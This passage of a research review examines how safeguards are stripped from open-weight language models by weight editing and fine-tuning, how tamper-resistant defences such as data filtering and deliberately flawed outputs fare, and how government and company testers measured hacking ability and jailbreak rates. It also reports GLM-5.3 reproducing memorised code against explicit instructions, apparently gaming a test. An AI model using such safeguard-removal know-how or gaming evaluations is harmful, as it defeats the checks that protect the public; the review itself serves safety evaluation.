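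The resistance of GLM 4.7 and Mistral-Large to weight editing in Hadetskyi and colleagues' tests is probably the best evidence against the claim that anyone can strip the safeguards from any model in minutes. However, Hadetskyi and colleagues used the same settings for every model so that they could compare them. A real attacker would adjust the settings, and would try fine-tuning if editing the weights failed. Hossain and colleagues allowed for both and found a method that worked on every model they tested. Neither team tried a full range of methods on GLM 4.7 or Mistral-Large, so the resistance of these two models to one untuned method doesn't show that they are safe to publish.

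Cost is also harder to estimate at this scale. The experiment on 24 models used about 600 hours of GPU time, or 25 hours per model on average, and ran on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. A security company can easily rent such a machine. A teenager with a gaming computer can't run a trillion-parameter model at all, with or without refusals. Adam Hadley, who directs the research group Tech Against Terrorism, calls this a logistics barrier in CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), and argues that it would disappear as soon as someone hosted a model with its refusals removed as a service. Hadley also wrote in July 2026 that it was not publicly known whether the newest and largest releases resist safeguard removal, citing Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

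### Damaged models and useless answers

A model that never refuses is dangerous only if it can still give competent answers. Early studies tested this poorly because they mostly counted refusals, many of them with software that searched answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Volkov warned that the usual success rate measures "an attempt to reply, not the quality of reply", and that a model with a high rate may be producing gibberish.

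Researchers usually check whether removing safeguards has made a model less capable by giving it ordinary tests before and after. Lermen and colleagues found that their altered 70-billion-parameter model scored 63% on a broad knowledge test, against 62% for the original, and 83% against 82% on a common-sense test. Volkov also found minimal losses. In the experiment on 24 models, the largest loss on the knowledge test was 2.8 percentage points, and no other model lost more than 0.6. However, these tests are mostly multiple-choice, and a model can keep choosing the right answers while getting worse at following long instructions or summarising documents accurately.

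Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, tested for that kind of damage in six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. He removed their safeguards in two ways, by fine-tuning the models and by editing their weights directly. The effects of the two methods differed most in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | After fine-tuning | After editing the weights |
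|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Score on general knowledge | 68.3% | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| Score on following instructions | 79.9% | 30.9% | 80.3% |
| Summaries with factual errors | 54.7% | 96.7% | 43.3% |

The fine-tuned version had lost most of its refusals, but it could barely follow instructions and got facts wrong in nearly every summary. The edited version refused even less and performed about as well as the original. Across all six models, general helpfulness fell by an average of 13.4% with fine-tuning and 2.2% with editing.

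Editing was not always the better method. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, it lowered the refusal rate only from 81.2% to 70.6% and still reduced helpfulness by 5.4%. Every altered model in the study still refused some harmful requests, at rates from 9.9% to 70.6%.

Halloran's fine-tuning results probably overstate how much an attacker has to damage a model to remove its safeguards. He used a method that other researchers had developed to get past the checks of companies that fine-tune models for customers. It hides a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. Someone who has the weights faces no such checks and can choose data that does less damage.

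Hossain and colleagues' results support this. When they searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without trying to preserve its abilities, its exam score fell from 59% to 18%. The resulting model readily answered harmful requests but had lost nearly all the ability that would have made its answers useful. When they required the model to keep at least 90% of its original score, they still found a highly harmful version. Careless attempts therefore often damage the model, but a careful attacker can usually avoid this, at least in models of this size. Halloran's own results lead to the same conclusion, since editing did little harm to most of his models.

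*TamperTest*, another testing framework, takes measurements throughout fine-tuning as well as before and after it. This could show whether a model loses its refusals well before its abilities start to suffer. Attackers would want to know if this happens, and developers would want to prevent it.

A model that does well on general benchmarks may still be of little use to a criminal. Halloran describes fewer refusals as necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability. After he fine-tuned the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, it refused far fewer harmful requests, but the share of its answers that would have helped with a simulated cyberattack fell from 80.5% to 60.1%. However, FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that the dangerous capabilities of Llama 3 models with their safeguards removed grew with size, so even good evidence that a small model is of little use for harm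 may not apply to larger ones.

Removing safeguards can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their uncensored counterparts make 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models never refused this task, yet the uncensored versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. They also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. None of the models, original or uncensored, predicted share prices well.

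The experiment covered only two pairs of models and one odd task, and the same person had made both uncensored versions, so it doesn't show how uncensored models behave in general. But a security analyst who downloads one for legitimate work should not assume that it differs from the original only in its refusals. Fafuła also found that one download came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, and had to repeat that part of the experiment. Similar carelessness may cause some of the damage in circulating copies.

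### Who would do it

Closed models that customers can fine-tune have a similar weakness. Hadley notes that ten examples and a few dollars were enough to remove the safety behaviour from one commercial model. However, the provider of a closed model can still patch or withdraw it.

The experimenters were all specialists who knew the literature and often had years of practice. What happens after open weights are released depends on people outside this group, and none of the experiments tested how many ordinary people could remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues say it is also unclear whether the need to obtain training data holds attackers back in practice. The skill and data required may hardly matter for a popular model, because one competent person can remove the safeguards and post the result, but they could matter a good deal for a specialised or very large model that few people want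 to alter.

It is even harder to find out what people do with a stripped model, because it runs on their own machines. Judging from the features of the technology, Hadley predicts that a stripped model on a private computer would suit terrorists very well, since it would be cheap, simple to use and invisible to any provider. He concedes that research on AI misuse covers what is technically possible much more than what terrorists are likely to adopt, and that organisations of every kind have been slow to take up AI.

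Removing safeguards now takes little GPU time, which makes a high value of *s* more plausible than it was in 2022, when removal took hundreds of GPU hours by Volkov's estimate. But *s* also depends on how patient and skilled the most dangerous users are, and a laboratory test of refusals cannot measure either.

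## Experiments on safeguards built to survive release

Tampering can remove a model's safeguards while leaving most of its knowledge in place, so publishing a model with safeguards is close to publishing one without them. Researchers have tried four ways to change this: leaving dangerous material out of the training data, deleting dangerous knowledge from a finished model, training the model to resist later changes, and training it so that a tampered copy gives wrong answers.

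In the invented example, a model without safeguards does harm of 60 and open weights do harm of 49.2. Training a model to resist changes lowers *s*, the share of potential harm that comes from people able to remove the safeguards. If *s* fell from 80% to 40%, open weights would do harm of 27.6, but the harm could return to 60 as soon as one of those people posted an uncensored copy. Leaving knowledge out of a model lowers the harm it could do without safeguards. If this halved that harm, even a widely shared uncensored copy would do harm of only 30.

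### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on all the data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main training run and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share discarded in that phase to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

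Nobody tested whether the models could help make a weapon. As a stand-in, O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions on related but fairly harmless biology, and dropped questions that a model could answer by spotting patterns in the options. On the original four-option exam, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. On a harder version that did not show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

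The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) on 305 million tokens of the kind of text filtered out of their training data. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid some of those added defences but did not improve the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

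In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is stronger than the paper's. The paper acknowledges that 10,000 training steps is not very much and that anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a later study by AISI, Oxford and others, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text.

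Obtaining the text may be an attacker's main obstacle. The collection used in the experiment, together with related data and exam questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think that gathering good data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. That would deter most individuals, but a restored copy can circulate once a single person or group has paid for the data.

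A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them with and without a summary of the relevant scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding a defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text largely prevented the models from using the summaries, but no model withstood fine-tuning and the summaries together.

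O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. This is convincing when the person needs a simple fact, but less so when a novice needs someone to explain and combine several papers. It is also unclear how well a model that lacks knowledge of a subject would search for it. Human experts find answers in their own field more easily than others do, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether this is also true of large language models.

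### Does filtering hold up elsewhere?

Later experiments support the claim that filtering is selective, but suggest that it is less durable. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, excluding proteins from viruses. Leaving them out made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but had little effect on other tasks, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. It cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest. An attacker would need protein sequences, which are probably easier to obtain than a library of expert text.

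Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they made one update in the opposite direction, to make the model worse at predicting medical documents they had filtered out. They then measured how much medical text the model needed to match one trained without filtering. A billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold increase, compared with threefold for their smallest model, so the method may work better at larger scales. However, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining.

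These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted medical text, an ability that probably returns sooner than the ability to answer expert questions.

Another approach lets the model learn dangerous material but confines it to parameters that the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this during pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves the knowledge into removable "experts", the specialised parts that make up many large models. Maiwald and colleagues note that confining knowledge can produce two models, one with the dangerous ability, for trusted users, and one without it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar split for closed models. The case for different release decisions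 would be much stronger with such a pair, because the models would differ in what they can do as well as in what they refuse.

Developers' progress on these safeguards is hard to judge. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering, but according to UK AISI the details of their methods and results are not public. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still counts filtering among the most durable defences, but advises against relying on it alone.

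### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, such as those of specialist virology. A model that was not trained on the relevant papers is unlikely to infer their results, and most users will never notice the gap. Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as producing toxic text. Models trained on data without such material did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

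Much of the knowledge needed for hacking is the same knowledge that programmers use. Finding a security flaw requires reading code closely and working out what it will do with unexpected input, which is also how people fix bugs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes AI's particular skill at finding flaws in public code to the availability of large training datasets. A developer could filter guides to writing malware out of the training data, but removing the underlying skill would probably require discarding a great deal of ordinary code, and few people would want the resulting coding assistant. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also damaging defensive work.

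Some useful knowledge is lost even when subjects are easier to separate. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, a measure of error on exam answers rose by 4.09 for medicine, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general subjects. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studied this problem in small models trained to store biology separately from everything else to varying degrees. Removing knowledge damaged other abilities more when that knowledge was more entangled with them. Hacking and programming probably overlap far more than medicine and biology do. Filtering may therefore be least useful in cybersecurity, where open-weight models are already close behind closed ones.

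### Defences added to a finished model

Pretraining a model again is expensive, so many researchers have instead tried to make finished models resistant to tampering. Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google re-examined two prominent attempts in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

One defence, Representation Noising, trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful questions and answers into random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), suppresses a model's knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons in a similar way. It then simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they make little progress. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed it could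 resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues repeated some of the original attacks on the published models, using the original code, and ran each one five times with different random choices. The published results fell within the range they found, so the developers had reported accurately but had been lucky. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on a biological weapons exam to about 45%, where guessing would score 25%. Each attack's best run of the five raised the score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. Representation Noising failed similarly at two of three settings. An attack that works one time in five needs five attempts on average, which is little protection if the attack is easy to repeat.

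Averaging also made TAR look stronger than it would be against a real attacker, who would choose a method that worked. Its headline figure was the mean result of 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one method on the same data. Only two used a type of fine-tuning that had largely broken the defence even in the developers' own tests.

Qi and colleagues also found that models often kept the knowledge they had supposedly "unlearned". An early TAR model scored at chance when it had to choose a letter, but above 45% when they asked the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning that version on text without the suppressed knowledge still largely restored its score, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had much the same effect on a model protected with Representation Noising.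 The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed a similar test, which is the best evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out instead of hiding it.

Simple methods have since defeated several other defences, including some that *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested with attacks that required no training at all.

### Making a stripped copy unreliable

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models falsehoods about biological threats by adding invented documents to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' exam scores, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

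Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, had more success with falsehoods that appear only after somebody tampers with the model to remove its refusals. The method simulates that removal during training and teaches the model to respond with fluent, confident answers that get a critical detail wrong, such as a quantity or a temperature. It also penalises changes to the untampered model, so that the released version keeps refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones properly. In a trial with a harmless marker phrase, the model produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before tampering and 99.98% afterwards.

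Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, tested the defence on eight models with chemical and biological requests that they had not seen in training. Seven met targets set in advance. Once their refusals were removed, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a fatal flaw, one that would make the procedure fail as written without a layperson knowing why. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for copies without the defence whose refusals had also been removed. The eighth model's rate was only 20%. Another AI model did most of the judging.

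| Stripped model | Flawed answers without the defence | Flawed answers with the defence | Requests for which 64 combined answers gave a usable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | no valid measurement |

A high rate of wrong answers is not enough to stop an attacker, who can ask the same question many times and combine the answers. This method recovered a fully usable procedure for 15 of 24 requests on Qwen3.5-27B despite the defence, compared with 2 of 24 on Qwen3-14B. Studies that only count refusals would also miss that the stripped copy of gpt-oss-20b was fatally wrong 45% of the time without any defence.

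Information from elsewhere weakens the deception. When Russinovich fine-tuned the stripped Qwen3-14B on unchecked answers from an unrelated uncensored model, the share of flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. The defence would be pointless if a public copy of the same model existed without it, so it can protect only new releases. It would be most useful for a model with dangerous knowledge that no public model already has.

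The defence could also harm innocent people, such as someone who downloads an uncensored copy for legitimate laboratory work and gets confident errors with no warning. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs were judged to pose a possible additional hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Russinovich therefore wants developers to disclose the defence. In terms of the asymmetry claim, the defence lowers both *r*, the extra risk of an uncensored copy, and *b*, its extra benefit.

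### Unsolved problems and credible tests

Developers often report that defences added after training withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that, in tests by other people, the best of these defences withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also list two unsolved problems, which are reliably removing knowledge from finished models and stopping a model from using dangerous text once an attacker can modify the model.

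Casper and colleagues ask how to filter training data across many languages and data types, whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless documents. They are also unsure whether developers can make models resistant enough to harmful fine-tuning to matter, since thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The survey found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release.

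Qi and colleagues point to the ratings for burglary safes as a better model for claims about safeguards. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could be just as specific about the types of tampering, the data and the amount of computing that its safeguard withstands.

Testers should design attacks for the particular defence, repeat them with different random choices and report the worst result. Shared benchmarks such as the one by Hossain and colleagues make defences easier to compare, but a fixed list of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence. If a developer claims to have removed knowledge, testers should rephrase the questions and fine-tune the model on unrelated text to see whether the knowledge returns. They should also check for damage to useful abilities. Finally, they should check whether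 the harmful answers are correct, because grading only for compliance gave the attacks on Russinovich's defended models a success rate of almost 100%.

Developers' own tests have a poor record, which is a good reason to have outsiders test these safeguards. They should report all the resources needed to defeat a safeguard, including data and expertise as well as GPU time. The resources needed by the most capable person likely to publish the result matter most.

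## Tests of what models can do without their safeguards

People can remove the refusals from many open-weight models for a few dollars, but the harm this adds depends on what the resulting model can do. Tests of these models come closest to measuring *r*, the extra risk in the asymmetry claim, although they measure only what a model can do, not how many people would use it to cause harm.

### The safety gap

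Developers of open-weight models typically look for dangerous behaviour only in the version with its safety training intact. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure what such tests miss. They wanted to know how well a model gives accurate, practical answers to harmful requests, which is its usable dangerous capability. The direct test would be to ask it realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. They knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be a security risk. Instead they measured two things separately and multiplied them:

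*usable dangerous capability = accuracy on a hazard test × rate of compliance with harmful requests*

The safety gap is this figure after somebody removes the safeguards, minus the figure before.

In a hypothetical example, a safety-trained model scores 70% on the hazard test and complies with 5% of harmful requests, so its usable dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Removing the safeguards lowers its test score to 68% but raises its compliance to 95%, which increases its usable dangerous capability to 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The safety gap is the difference, 0.611, and comes entirely from the increase in compliance.

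For the real measurements, the hazard test was a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological weapons. Its questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The harmful requests were 283 AI-written, open-ended questions about biological weapons. Another AI model judged whether each answer complied.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and hardly changed when they removed the safeguards. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while those without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Usable dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for all the original models except the 70-billion-parameter one, which complied more often than the others. In the models without safeguards, usable dangerous capability grew with size. The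 Qwen 2.5 family showed the same pattern.

Scores rise with model size mainly because larger models know more. If every Llama model with its safeguards removed complied 95% of the time, the smallest would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81. A developer that tested only the safety-trained versions would see similarly low scores for both and might conclude that the larger model was no more dangerous to publish.

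### What the multiplication hides

Guessing raises the score this formula gives. Each exam question has four options, so a model with no knowledge of biology that agreed to everything would score about 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.24. Always picking the longest option, a trick that O'Brien and colleagues found, scores 46% on the same exam and would give 0.44. The smallest Llama's 0.52 therefore shows much less dangerous knowledge than it appears to. Guessing also hides some of the growth in knowledge with model size. A standard correction for random guessing lowers the smallest model's exam score from 55% to 40% and the largest model's from 85% to 80%, so the largest model's score is about twice the smallest's, rather than one and a half times.

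Multiplying also assumes that whether a model refuses a request is unrelated to whether it could answer it correctly. This assumption matters least for models that refuse nearly everything or nearly nothing, as in the invented example. There, the share of requests that get a correct answer could be between 0 and 0.05 before removal and between 0.63 and 0.68 afterwards, so the true gap is between 0.58 and 0.68. But for a model that complies half the time and is right half the time, the product is 0.25, while the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.50.

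A harder problem is that the two halves of the formula use different questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on the same subject, in which case the formula overestimates the danger. The formula also leaves out how well the model writes. Fine-tuning the safeguards away typically made answers to ordinary trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage in the larger models, and none of this shows up in the exam scores. Editing the weights directly did little such damage. The formula can also underestimate the danger. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* warns that its small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do once its safeguards are removed.

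Finally, a small gap can be a good or a bad sign. Suppose the original model in the example had complied with 95% of harmful requests before its safeguards were removed. Its figure would be 0.665 before removal and 0.646 after, a gap of −0.019. By this measure, removing the safeguards would make the model very slightly safer, but only because they had stopped very little. The gap measures how much the safeguards were holding back, which is what the asymmetry claim is about. Anyone deciding whether to publish the weights also needs the figure after removal.

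### Making a model worse on purpose

A well-funded attacker could remove a model's refusals and also train it to be better at causing harm. OpenAI tested this before publishing its gpt-oss models, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then specialised it in two fields. For biology, the training used tasks related to creating biological threats, and the model could browse the web. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. In terms of the formula, OpenAI tried to raise accuracy as well as compliance. The specialised models had no working safeguards, so OpenAI was testing harmful-purpose models that it had built to find out how dangerous such a model could be.

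The specialised versions did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below "High" on its own risk scale. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance because o3 came with safeguards that an altered gpt-oss lacks, and a criminal may find a weaker model that always helps more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The comparison with other open-weight models is more relevant because it comes close to measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. The problem with this measure is that the baseline rises with every release.

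OpenAI also chose the attacks and the threshold, and it wanted to release the model. But few attackers have nearly as much computing power or knowledge of OpenAI's models, so its result was a fairly convincing upper limit on what attackers could do with the model in 2025. Later attackers may exceed that limit by applying better training methods to the same published weights.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3*, the newer model's page on Hugging Face, both use the same base model, and every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores at exploitation, which means turning software flaws into working attacks. Z.ai wrote that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Only the speed can have been a surprise, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported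 that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find flaws. A worst-case estimate for GLM-5.2 made in June, using training methods slightly worse than those behind GLM-5.3, would have proved far too low by August. A criminal gang has far fewer resources than Z.ai, but a hostile government might have at least as many.

### Models that hardly need stripping

Government testers have mostly left the safety training of recent open-weight models in place. This made little difference to the results, at least for hacking, because the models rarely refused.

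AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, and the two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, each covering a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

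Safety training was active in both open-weight models but barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, which AISI handled by retrying a few times. The open models also cost less to run. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress than the other two. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts may accept a low success rate.

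The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models but kept every model's safety training in place. The scores therefore compare the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

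CAISI tested the safeguards separately, this time with the closed models' filters on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and publicly known prompting tricks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) without an overtly malicious purpose. In biology, it answered more of the sensitive questions than the US models did, and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so the biology results measure only the compliance half of the formula.

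CAISI calls these safeguard results a lower bound because it tried only prompts. GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits, though, so removing its refusals can't add much there. Its safety gap is probably close to zero for a competent hacker who describes the work in neutral terms, and a good deal larger for a less skilled one who states a criminal purpose. A ready-made uncensored copy would mostly help the less skilled hacker. This weakens the asymmetry claim as applied to GLM-5.2, though it hardly reflects well on the model.

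In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 while it was still available only as a hosted service. They again used closed models with their filters off. Kimi K3 kept its safeguards but still attempted every attack. On the 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

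Both assessments used ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The table also includes Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, as reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
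|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% and 24% | CAISI; UK AISI / CAISI |

GLM-5.2 has two scores because the two assessments disagreed slightly, so a difference of two or three points between models means very little. The scores also give partial credit for steps towards a working exploit, so they greatly understate how far Kimi K3 is behind for an attacker who needs to run code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, more than half of Mythos Preview's 57.2%, but it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

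### GLM-5.3 and its critics

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because it thought the model was so capable at hacking. After Z.ai released them, Anthropic published a study of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

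Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past Z.ai's safeguards on GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious actors, but added that defenders can benefit from it too.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so a finding that Z.ai's free model is dangerous could help Anthropic with customers and legislators. Z.ai also has a reason to want high scores, because they attract users. Since both companies could benefit from high scores, their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

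Several others, though, have found much the same on capability. CAISI published its own assessment twelve days before Anthropic's and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Z.ai's 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, which fits the near-tie that Anthropic found, though the set-ups may have differed. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

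The security firm Irregular tested the officially released version on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

How far GLM-5.3 trails the closed models depends on the test. Anthropic's comparison suggests a lag of about four months, since Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 from August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gets the figure in the title from an index that combines many tests for the research group Epoch AI. Irregular saw similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. A developer can train a model hard on one skill and close the gap there first, so the four-month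 figure probably reflects exploit building more than hacking in general.

Anthropic's claims about safeguards have less support. CAISI found milder results for GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests, and the usual prompting tricks often backfired. CAISI tested an older model against different attacks, so both findings could be right. The comparison with Claude calls for the most caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and chose the attacks. A determined attacker might not use the same techniques on Claude as the simple ones that work on GLM-5.3. Because the weights are public, it hardly matters for the release decision whether the true bypass rate is 64% or 100%.

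Another reason to be careful with hacking scores is that tests with planted flaws can overstate how well a model finds new ones. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular found that code the model had reconstructed from memory played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. A model that has memorised the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. That wouldn't work on an undiscovered flaw, because the memorised copy would contain the same flaw.

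### Comparing answers with a web search

A hacking test can check whether an exploit works. For requests about weapons or planning an attack, testers have to judge text and compare it with what a person could have found without the model. Tech Against Terrorism included this comparison in a 2026 pilot of 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed.

In the pilot, graders assessed nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single text question, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. Two of the models had their safeguards removed and were tested alongside their ordinary versions. The other 25 had their usual safeguards. For a baseline, an automated agent ran equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar time. Graders then judged how far the model's answer went beyond that baseline.

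About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would provide. Models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it in full. Simply counting warnings would have classed these answers as good behaviour. Models complied with 17% of requests that openly declared a wish to cause harm, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher.

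The two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These rates are five or six times the pilot-wide average for users who admit to bad intentions, but little more than twice the average for users who lie. As with GLM-5.2, removing the safeguards helps people most when they are bad at getting around them.

Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information the searches had found. Nine gave at least one that was technically accurate and practical enough to act on. These counts may overstate the problem, because the pilot collected about 90 responses per model and a single such answer was enough for a model to be counted. But the pilot did not allow repeat requests after a refusal, which a real user can make, so the compliance rates are probably too low.

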